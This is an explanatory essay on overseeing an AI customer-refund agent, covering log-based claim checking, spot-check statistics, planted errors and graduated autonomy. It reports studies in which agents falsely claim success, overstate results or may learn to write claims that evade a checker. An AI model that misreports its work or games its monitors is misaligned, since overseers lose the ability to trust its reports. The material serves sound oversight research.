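*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning such as rejected plans. That log might show that the agent considered paying cash for a late return and decided against it. The document leaves tamper protection to whoever deploys the agent, so the shop can't assume the vendor has switched it on.

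### Checking claims against the log

Even with a good log, a reviewer has to find the entries that bear on a claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that copies the records of an agent's session and arranges them in a graph. Related records, such as a command and its output, form a unit, and related units form a phase of the work. Labelled links show which step produced a file, which test checked it and which evidence supports a claim. A reviewer can use the graph to trace a claim back to the original record.

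In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and mentioned only one passing test run in its final status. The graph showed two runs that had covered different behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the tests supported.

Kim and colleagues present two examples but no test of accuracy. The copied records are reliable, but a language model groups and links them, and it can make mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the graph as an aid to auditing, not a source of truth. If a digest used these links, each "supports" link would also need to be checked as a claim.

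Yang and colleagues went further and automated the judgement. Their tool, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check the agent's complete report against the record of everything before it. It picks out the claims it can check and looks for the kinds of problem they had already catalogued, such as overstated success. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes its evidence. It is not given anything that happened after the report, such as a user's complaint.

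They tested it on claims that researchers had already judged. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims caught 59.71%, with 78.75% of its flags correct. For a set of 100 claims of which 20 are unfaithful, roughly the proportion in their sample, this would mean:

| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
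|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 17 | 12 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 3 | 8 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 2 | 3 |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. FaithDetector detected that users had to press a "Load more" button, which the simple request missed. But FaithDetector also rejected a claim that installing software had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The researchers had accepted that claim as a normal effect of the installation.

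These are good results, but claims nobody extracted from a report don't count as misses, and the researchers' labels may share some of the detector's mistakes. The test also covered individual coding reports, not digests. For refunds, a tool like this could check "emailed the customer" against the log, but it couldn't easily check "the refund was correct" unless the log included the policy and the facts of the case.

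Other automatic judges have done much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small language model to decide whether an action in the log supported each claim, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand.

| | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepted the claim | 29 | 7 |
| Human rejected the claim | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human 36%. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human rejected, and its agreement with the human was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The claims were harder than average, because simple matching rules had already handled the easier ones. Still, a "verified by AI" label based on this model's judgments would be wrong more often than right.

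Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar weakness in work closer to refunds. One of the study's benchmarks, tau2-bench, tests agents in simulated customer-service conversations. In the parts where only the agent could act, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. Advani tried five models as judges with five kinds of prompt, and none detected these false claims with an AUROC above 0.65. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

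Advani trained simple programs on word frequencies, and these did better, with an AUROC of 0.83. They need little computing power, but they require examples with known outcomes and may stop working if a new model phrases its messages differently. Advani recommends them only for deciding which cases to look at first.

The shop should therefore test any automatic checker on its own refunds before relying on it. A colleague could judge 100 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, then count how many unsupported claims the checker had accepted. Changing what the checker looks for may also help. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a model reviewing a one-line fix that had failed gave it an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs instead, the model found that a later step would still drop the missing information, and gave the fix a 25% chance. Across all 100 tasks, looking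 for bugs reduced overconfidence but cost about twice as much.

A checker can also lose its value if a vendor trains the agent against it. Yang and colleagues warn that the agent may learn to write claims that evade it. The agent could also learn to claim less, since withdrawing a partly true claim avoids the penalty. In one of their cases, an agent said it had updated seven places in a program but had missed one. A good correction would still report the six updates and flag the missing one, so they suggest that evaluators also penalise reports that hedge too much.

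### Finding decisions nobody disclosed

Checking claims one by one can't reveal a decision that the report never mentions. Sun and colleagues built a test called AgentMonBench to measure how well language models find such decisions in software work. It has three sets of 100 examples:

- SpecGAP removes several conditions from a project's written requirements, and the model has to find behaviour in the code that the requirements no longer cover. One removed condition was a rule for scoring unanswered questions that could reverse a ranking.
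- SilentSwap changes five behaviours in a program without causing its existing tests to fail. For instance, the program might accept answers with a similar meaning where the requirements demand an exact match.
- FeedbackTrace takes real coding sessions and stops just before the user objects to something. The model has to identify the decision that the user should have been asked about, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

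FeedbackTrace tests the situation closest to a week of refunds. When given the raw record, the eight models it tested scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the right decision.

The researchers then tried organising the record before the model reads it, using a method they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software, not a language model, splits the record into pieces and keeps a reference to each piece's source. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each consisting of a request, the agent's action and its response, and then groups the behaviours by task. The model reads this version and decides what the user needs to know. Scores on FeedbackTrace rose for seven of the eight models, but the best score was still only 0.52.

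Sun and colleagues examined the remaining failures of three models on FeedbackTrace. The relevant events were in view every time, but the models didn't recognise which decision mattered.

False alarms are another problem. In a separate test, half of the examples contained a decision worth disclosing. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the FeedbackTrace examples with such a decision and 16% of those without one. If ten of the week's 200 refunds involved an undisclosed decision, those rates would produce about 36 alerts, five of them real. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% but also flagged 84% of the examples without such a decision, so it would send the manager about 169 alerts.

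For refunds, simple counts might work better. Software can report that the agent chose store credit in 28 of 30 late returns without assessing why that matters, as long as someone has listed in advance the points where policy allows a choice. A model could then look for choices nobody listed, such as those involving the broken seals.

Another option is to prompt the agent to review its own work. Sun and colleagues built the graph into OpenAI's coding agent, along with instructions to check for ambiguities, changes of plan and unsupported results. In all five cases, including the stored response and the changed random numbers, the agent disclosed a problem that it hadn't properly disclosed without the tool. But they ran each case only once with the tool and once without it, and they built the cases around problems that such a review should catch.

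### What to leave out in a quiet week

Most weeks won't need two tables. Figures for kinds of request that look normal can go into a single total, and confirmed payments need only a count. The confidence line can wait until there are enough checked cases to give a useful hit rate. A quiet week might come down to this:

> The agent received 200 requests. It finished 198, skipped none, and has 2 waiting. There is one known error, of $12, which has been corrected. Spot checks of 10 finished requests found no errors, and nobody has checked the other 188. Over the past eight weeks, 7 of 80 spot-checked requests were wrong. The model, tools and mix of requests have not changed. No new decisions or departures from instructions were found.

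A digest has to include some lines even when there is nothing to report. If it mentions model changes only when they happen, a manager who sees no such line can't tell whether the model stayed the same or nobody checked, so the line should say "none" when there were no changes. For decisions and departures, "none found" is more accurate, because a model searching for them could easily miss half.

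A shorter, tidier digest could make a supervisor more confident without helping them catch more errors, as the clearer display seems to have done in the Magentic-UI experiment. The better refund digest therefore shouldn't put a green tick beside anything that rests only on the agent's word, and it should give the number of unchecked refunds in the main text, not in a footnote. Enke's results suggest that such a reminder of what wasn't checked could help, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how reports written to their recommendations affect readers' decisions.

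## Random checks and tests of the supervisor's judgment

The refund manager couldn't tell from a year of digests whether they were in world A, where the agent gets 10% of requests wrong, or world B, where it gets 2% wrong. They can usually find out with a few dozen spot checks.

Both digests list four errors, which leaves 196 requests. In world A, 16 of those are wrong, and in world B none are. If somebody fully examines 30 of the 196, chosen at random, the chance that all 30 turn out to be right is:

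(180/196) × (179/195) × … × (151/167) ≈ 0.06

The thirty checks find at least one wrong refund about 94% of the time in world A and never in world B, so a single wrong refund rules out world B. If all thirty checks are clean, a manager who began with even odds should think world A only about 6% likely.

The supervisor can also use the checks to estimate the disclosure rate. If two of the 30 are wrong, that suggests about 13 wrong refunds among the 196. Adding the four reported errors gives 17, so the agent disclosed about 24% of its errors. This estimate is rough because two errors in 30 checks is compatible with anything from about two to 43 wrong refunds among the 196.

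### Who picks the cases and who checks them

A colleague or a separate system can do the checks, as in the example digest, so the manager still reads only digests. But the agent shouldn't pick the cases. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. In one test, GPT-6 Sol picked 17 of 1,008 requests, a plausible number, but all 17 were among the 18 requests whose ID numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who controlled the IDs could therefore have kept a request out of review. In a similar test, the other three models picked none, two and four requests.

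When software supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly. An even simpler method is to have the software draw the sample itself after the agent finishes the cases, so the agent can't know which ones somebody will check.

The sample also has to include unflagged cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of those. Reviewing flagged transcripts may be a sensible way to look for serious misbehaviour, but it gives little evidence about the transcripts the monitors pass.

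*PaperAnchor* (2026) studied agents that draft research papers. The researchers sampled 300 of the 1,192 numbers that the agents had added or changed, before looking up what any automatic checker had concluded about them. Two AI audits agreed that 13 of the 300 (about 4%) were wrong.

The same study suggests that the choice of checker matters. Of 13 errors that a human checker found, an AI audit agent caught only two, while a program that recomputed the numbers from the raw data caught 11.

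### What a clean batch rules out

If a share p of refunds is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so n checks that find no errors rule out error rates above that level at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty checks without an error allow an error rate of up to about 10%, and 300 allow up to about 1%, though the true rate may be far lower.

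Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that nobody has observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. Both questions apply to *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a system of agents that collects and combines studies of people working with AI. An audit agent rechecked the data that another agent had extracted from 30 randomly chosen papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the rule, up to 10% of papers could still contain such an error, and more if the audit agent missed any.

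The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, and there the limits get much looser. If the 30 checks roughly follow the mix of requests, an entirely clean batch leaves these possibilities open (the exact formula replaces 3/n here, because the approximation is poor below about 30 checks):

| Kind of request | Clean checks | Highest error rate still possible |
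|---|---|---|
| Unopened item | 18 | 15% |
| Opened packaging | 6 | 39% |
| Late return | 5 | 45% |
| Damaged item | 1 | 95% |
| All | 30 | 10% |

A manager who wants to be calibrated for each kind of request needs many more checks than one who only wants the average.

Random checks are close to useless against errors that are very rare and very expensive. Suppose that once in 10,000 refund requests, the agent misplaces a decimal point and pays out $20,000 instead of $200. At 200 requests a week, this happens about once a year, and a weekly check of 30 requests has a 15% chance of including the bad one. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean checks, or 1,000 weeks of them. The shop should instead make the payment software block any refund larger than the original purchase, and have a person approve the largest refunds. Such rules only catch errors that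 somebody has anticipated, but the same is true of most human checkers.

### Checking risky cases more often

The manager can find more errors with the same number of checks by concentrating them where errors are likely. Suppose that in world A, 40 of the 196 requests involve opened packaging, and 12 of those are wrong, compared with only four of the other 156. The manager checks 20 of the opened-packaging requests and ten of the others, and finds six wrong refunds, all on opened packaging.

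Six out of 30 is 20%, which greatly overstates the problem because the checks were aimed at the worst cases. To correct for this, each check has to count for the number of requests it represents:

- each opened-packaging check represents 40 ÷ 20 = 2 requests, so six errors represent 12
- each of the other checks represents 156 ÷ 10 = 15.6 requests, and zero errors represent zero

The estimate is 12 wrong refunds out of 196, or about 6%. The true figure is 16, or about 8%.

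The estimate is very sensitive to errors in the group with few checks. If one of those ten had also been wrong, the estimate would have risen from 12 to almost 28. So the shop shouldn't move nearly all of its checks to the risky cases, and it should never stop checking any kind of request entirely, because reweighting can't recover errors in a group that nobody samples.

The software could group requests by whether the agent opened the policy page or by whether it reported low confidence, instead of by kind of refund, as long as it sorts them before anyone sees the results.

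### When to add weeks together

Thirty checks a week for ten weeks make 300, which is enough to rule out an error rate above 1% if none of them finds an error. Adding the weeks together is valid only if the agent, its tools, its instructions and the refund policy stayed the same, so the count should restart when any of these changes.

Thirty checks rarely reveal a difference between the old and new models, so similar results don't justify keeping the old checks. If a new model doubled the error rate from 4% to 8%, the expected number of errors in 30 checks would rise from 1.2 to 2.4, which is too small a change to detect reliably. A better compromise is to show the old record on a separate line.

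A change in the mix of requests is less of a problem if the shop has kept its check results for each kind of request, because the manager can use them to calculate the new expected error rate without waiting for new checks. Suppose opened-packaging requests double from 40 to 80 of the 196, and the agent still gets 30% of them wrong and about 2.6% of the rest. The expected error rate then rises from 8% to 14%.

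Combining several weeks' results can also hide a slow decline that nobody has announced, so the example digest gave the latest week's result beside the eight-week total.

### When the checkers miss errors

Spot checks can understate the error rate, because a checker may open a wrong refund and not notice the error. The programmers in "Looks Fine to Me" missed most of the silent defects they reviewed. The arithmetic so far does not account for such misses.

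A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, fixes this if the shop knows how good its checkers are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that checkers' reports mix errors they caught with false alarms:

found rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong refunds that checkers recognise, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct refunds that they wrongly reject. Solving for the true rate gives:

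true rate = (found rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If checkers catch 40% of errors, raise no false alarms and flag 4% of refunds, the true error rate is 4% ÷ 40% = 10%. If they also rejected 2% of correct refunds, the estimate would fall by almost half, to (4 − 2) ÷ (40 − 2), or about 5%.

Checkers' mistakes can also make an agent look worse than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers an AI judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system that is right 90% of the time would score 84% with this judge, and one that is right half the time would score 60%. The score would be accurate only for a system that is right 75% of the time.

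The correction is unreliable when the checker is very poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, a change of one percentage point in the found rate would move the estimate by ten points.

A result of zero errors is even harder to interpret. If checkers are known to catch 40% of errors, 30 clean checks still allow an error rate of up to about 25%, compared with 10% if they catch every error. If nobody knows the catch rate, the checks set no upper limit on the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an AI judge for agents that handle transactions, and concludes that a reported error rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without independent data from people.

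### Planting known errors

The shop can measure the catch rate by planting errors. Somebody takes old cases that a careful person has confirmed as correct, puts an error into each, and slips them into the checkers' queue. If checkers find 8 of 20 errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%. The digest software removes the planted cases from the totals, and the payment software must never act on them.

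Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the supervisor's catch rate, since catching eight of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 64%. If the supervisor finds errors in 4% of refunds, the share that are actually wrong could then be between 6% and 21%, before allowing for sampling error in the 4% itself. The queue should also include correct cases, to measure false alarms.

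Planted errors can also easily be too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. In the first attempt, the models found nearly everything, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, no system pointed out that one paper lacked a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

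If the shop plants only wrong amounts and duplicate payments, its checkers will probably look better than they are, and the corrected error rate will be too low. It should also plant cases where something is missing, such as a photo the policy requires. Even then, as Litvak acknowledges, nobody knows how closely planted errors match natural ones.

Planting all 20 in one afternoon would cause a different problem, because people find more errors when errors are common. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the everyday work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer,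 and missed 12% of the cancers. In the laboratory, all six detected the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

A shop that tested its checkers in a special session might likewise measure a catch rate of 88% when the everyday rate was 70%. If the checkers then found errors in 7% of everyday work, the shop would estimate the true error rate at 8% instead of 10%. Evans and colleagues suggest making planted cases a routine part of quality audits. Their own version took a lot of work because they had to invent patient records, link them to the images and block the results from becoming official diagnoses.

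### Why people miss rare errors

The mammogram study followed a well-known laboratory result. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of pictures did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people had mostly seen the rare targets but pressed "absent" too quickly out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without corrections, people missed 31% of rare targets and 10% of common ones. With corrections, those rates fell to 10% and 4%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant.

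That is a good objection to the original experiment, but it probably doesn't help the shop much. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an image, so Fleck and Mitroff thought such slips were unlikely to explain missed tumours. Evans and colleagues still found a large difference between radiologists' results in the clinic and in the laboratory. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain all of it, but a refund checker's work is much closer to a radiologist's than to a rapid series of key presses.

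A meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean journals favoured striking results.

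Feedback after every case made people even more reluctant to report a target, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there had been no target. Telling refund checkers each time they were right to pass a case may therefore be a mistake.

Rarity also affects detection separately for each kind of target. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A checker who reliably notices duplicate payments could still miss the one refund a year that goes to a stranger's account.

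A checker who expects few errors might also catch fewer of them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI-written briefs that had an error rate of 30%. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer facts per brief, though checking everything took only nine lookups. The experiment didn't test people, but keeping the digest's reassuring figures from whoever does the spot checks is an easy precaution.

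### What airports have learned

Airports have planted errors on the largest scale. With threat image projection, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of real luggage. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was artificial. Many countries require the system. At many airports in the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

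In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the threats that software had added to X-ray images. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag.

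A screener can learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats, and their hit rate would then overstate how many real threats they would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic. In the refund queue, a planted case might stand out because it has no earlier messages from the customer. Like Riz à Porta and colleagues, the shop could ask its checkers which cases looked planted.

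Planted errors may also help people catch more real ones, but this is less certain. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays with known targets and feedback. A second experiment had two kinds of target, and the benefit for each kind depended on how many of the planted targets were of that kind. So planting duplicate payments probably wouldn't help checkers notice that an agent had misread a policy.

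Other results are less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also led to more false alarms. The main reason to plant errors in the refund queue is therefore to measure the checkers' performance, though it might also improve their work.

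### How often to check

Thomas Sheridan, whose model of supervision researchers later extended with a "Wait" stage, presented a procedure in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) for choosing how long to wait between looks at a process to get the highest payoff. The procedure assumes that the supervisor adjusts the controls after each look, using the best information they have. The supervisor works out in advance what the possible observations would be worth, given the decisions those observations would lead to.

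A much simpler calculation shows the trade-off. Let c be the cost of a round of checks, w the chance in any week that the agent gets worse, and L the weekly loss until somebody notices. With rounds T weeks apart, the checks cost c/T a week. A decline goes unnoticed for T/2 weeks on average, which costs w × L × T/2 a week. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2c ÷ (w × L))

Thirty checks at $2 each cost $60. Suppose the agent has a one in 20 chance each week of slipping from world B to world A, which would add 16 undisclosed errors a week at $40 each, or $640 a week. Then T is √(120 ÷ 32), or about 1.9 weeks, so the shop should do a round of checks roughly every fortnight. If each error cost four times as much, the interval would halve. This assumes that every round detects the decline. Thirty perfect checks would detect it about 94% of the time, but careless checkers would detect it less often.

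People don't seem to choose such intervals well without help. In an experiment by Sheridan and Rouse, people predicting the output of a randomly fluctuating system tended to avoid looking far ahead, even when that was the best strategy. A manager might similarly read digests every day when fortnightly checks would be more useful.

The trade magazine Quality Digest similarly advises factories to base the frequency of sampling on how often the process is likely to change and on what sampling costs. Many changes to an agent are announced. If the agent gets a new model on Wednesday, the supervisor has good reason to check 30 refunds on Thursday, even if no check is scheduled then.

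At these prices, checking every unlisted refund would pay for itself in world A if checkers caught every error. But if they catch only 40%, it pays for itself only when more than 12.5% of those refunds are wrong, so in world A it would lose money. Improving the checkers may then be a better investment than more checks.

### How many errors to tolerate

Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector examines a fixed number of items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are defective. The shop could use the same method to decide whether the agent may keep handling a given kind of refund. The table gives the chance that an agent passes under two such rules, assuming the checkers make no mistakes.

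| True error rate | 30 checks, none wrong | 100 checks, at most 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 55% | 95% |
| 5% | 21% | 44% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |

The first rule needs fewer checks and nearly always stops an agent with a 10% error rate, but it also stops a good agent with a 2% error rate almost half of the time. With 100 checks, the shop can tolerate a few errors and still stop the bad agent.

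*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates that if 10% of items would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 44 have a 99% chance. If 5% would fail, the same chances require 45 and 90 audits. The paper concludes that at low failure rates auditors also need to look for signs of risk. The figures assume that failures are independent, so errors with a shared cause would require more audits.

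### Making the agent earn its autonomy

A supervisor can also agree in advance on what the results will lead to. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose that an agent should earn autonomy separately for each skill. The agent at first only observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then does work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone while the person handles exceptions.

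Promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window of consecutive work that a person had to correct. After the first step, an agent moves up only if:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier
- the rate is also below a fixed limit
- enough of its outputs meet a quality threshold, where the system has a validated way to score quality
- a person authorises the promotion

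Demotion is easier. The system automatically demotes the agent if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the agent's work differs too much from what it has handled before.

Setting the rules in advance helps, because a manager who decides week by week can always find a reason to overlook one bad result. The automatic demotion is also sensible, since it doesn't depend on the manager noticing anything. But the first condition is odd because it requires the correction rate to be falling, so an agent that needs corrections in a steady 1% of cases would never qualify.

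The more serious problem is that people correct only the errors they notice, so a low correction rate could mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this, citing research on complacency, and recommend occasionally planting errors to monitor the reviewer. The problem is worst at the top level, where the person sees only exceptions, because the correction rate then depends on the agent's disclosure rate and worlds A and B look the same again. For an agent that the manager supervises through digests, the shop should use the error rate from spot checks, adjusted for the errors the checkers miss.

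Short windows also let bad agents pass. If the limit is 2% and a window contains 50 refunds, an agent with a 5% error rate would pass about 28% of the time, even with perfect checkers. Weber and Taneja work for the company that developed the system. Their small pilot tested how the system measures and restores the quality of answers, but not whether the rules promote the right agents.

### Scoring the supervisor's forecasts

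Spot checks show how often the agent is right. To test whether the manager knows this, the manager could write down what share of each kind of refund they expect to be wrong before the digest shows the week's spot-check results. Writing it down first matters because someone who has just seen three errors in ten can easily believe they expected them.

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome across the checked refunds, where the outcome is 1 if the refund was wrong and 0 if it was right. A perfect score is 0. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

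Say the manager forecasts that 5% of opened-packaging refunds are wrong, and three of the ten checked turn out to be. The score for that kind is:

(3 × (0.05 − 1)² + 7 × (0.05 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = 0.2725

A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, and no single forecast for all ten refunds could have done better. The difference of 0.0625 is the square of the gap between 5% and 30%, and is the part that the manager could have avoided by being better calibrated. A full week might look like this:

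| Kind of request | Forecast | Wrong | Brier score | Best possible | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened item | 2% | 0 of 10 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Opened packaging | 5% | 3 of 10 | 0.2725 | 0.21 | 0.0625 |
| Late return | 5% | 0 of 5 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Damaged item | 20% | 1 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| All 30 checks | – | 4 of 30 | 0.118 | 0.097 | 0.021 |

Nearly all of the avoidable part comes from opened packaging, so the feedback in the next digest could be one line: "You expected 5% of opened-packaging refunds to be wrong, and checkers found that 3 of 10 were." That is more useful to most managers than a score of 0.118, though the score is better for following progress over several months.

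One week of results is weak evidence. Three errors in ten is compatible with a true error rate from 7% to 65%, so a forecast of 5% might have been only slightly too low. The overall score also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Anyone who forecasts zero errors for a very accurate agent will score well, so it makes sense to compare the manager's score with that of a simple rule, such as repeating last month's error rate.

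Checkers who miss errors would distort the feedback too. If they catch 40% of errors and the true error rate is 10%, a manager who correctly forecasts 10% will on average score worse than one who forecasts 4%. The manager would learn from these scores to be overconfident. The manager should therefore forecast the error rate that the checkers will find, and the digest should convert that into a forecast of the true rate using the share of planted errors that the checkers catch.

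### Whether feedback improves calibration

People can learn from this kind of feedback, at least while they are getting it, as the participants in *Learning to Trust* did. In *Looks Fine to Me*, feedback hardly changed the programmers' confidence, but each received only three results, which may be too few to change anyone's general sense of how often they are right.

In an older experiment, *Training for Calibration* (1980), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff held 11 sessions in which people answered 200 questions, stated how likely each answer was to be right, and then saw detailed results. People became much better calibrated, and the first round of feedback produced nearly all of the improvement. The skill carried over to some related tasks but not to others. At 30 spot checks a week, the refund manager would need about seven weeks to see 200 outcomes, as many as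 in one session. A manager who later took over the invoice agent might have to learn again.

The best evidence that such gains last comes from forecasting tournaments about world politics. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probability improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% relative to an untrained group in each of four yearly tournaments. The training taught methods of reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The forecasters also volunteered and made forecasts regularly, unlike a manager running a shop.

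Neither study involved supervising an agent, and an agent can change in ways that make a well-learned estimate wrong, so it seems safer to keep asking the manager for forecasts than to train them once. Forecasting four numbers a week takes about a minute. If the forecasts stay the same for months while the spot-check results change, the manager has probably stopped paying attention to the results.

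A good forecast doesn't show that the manager understands why the agent fails. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly in companies that develop AI. Auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research to explain, without help from AI, its design, its results and how it can fail. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work. Such an audit would be far too much work for a refund desk, but an employer could ask the manager which refunds the agent tends to get wrong, and why, before letting it handle larger ones.
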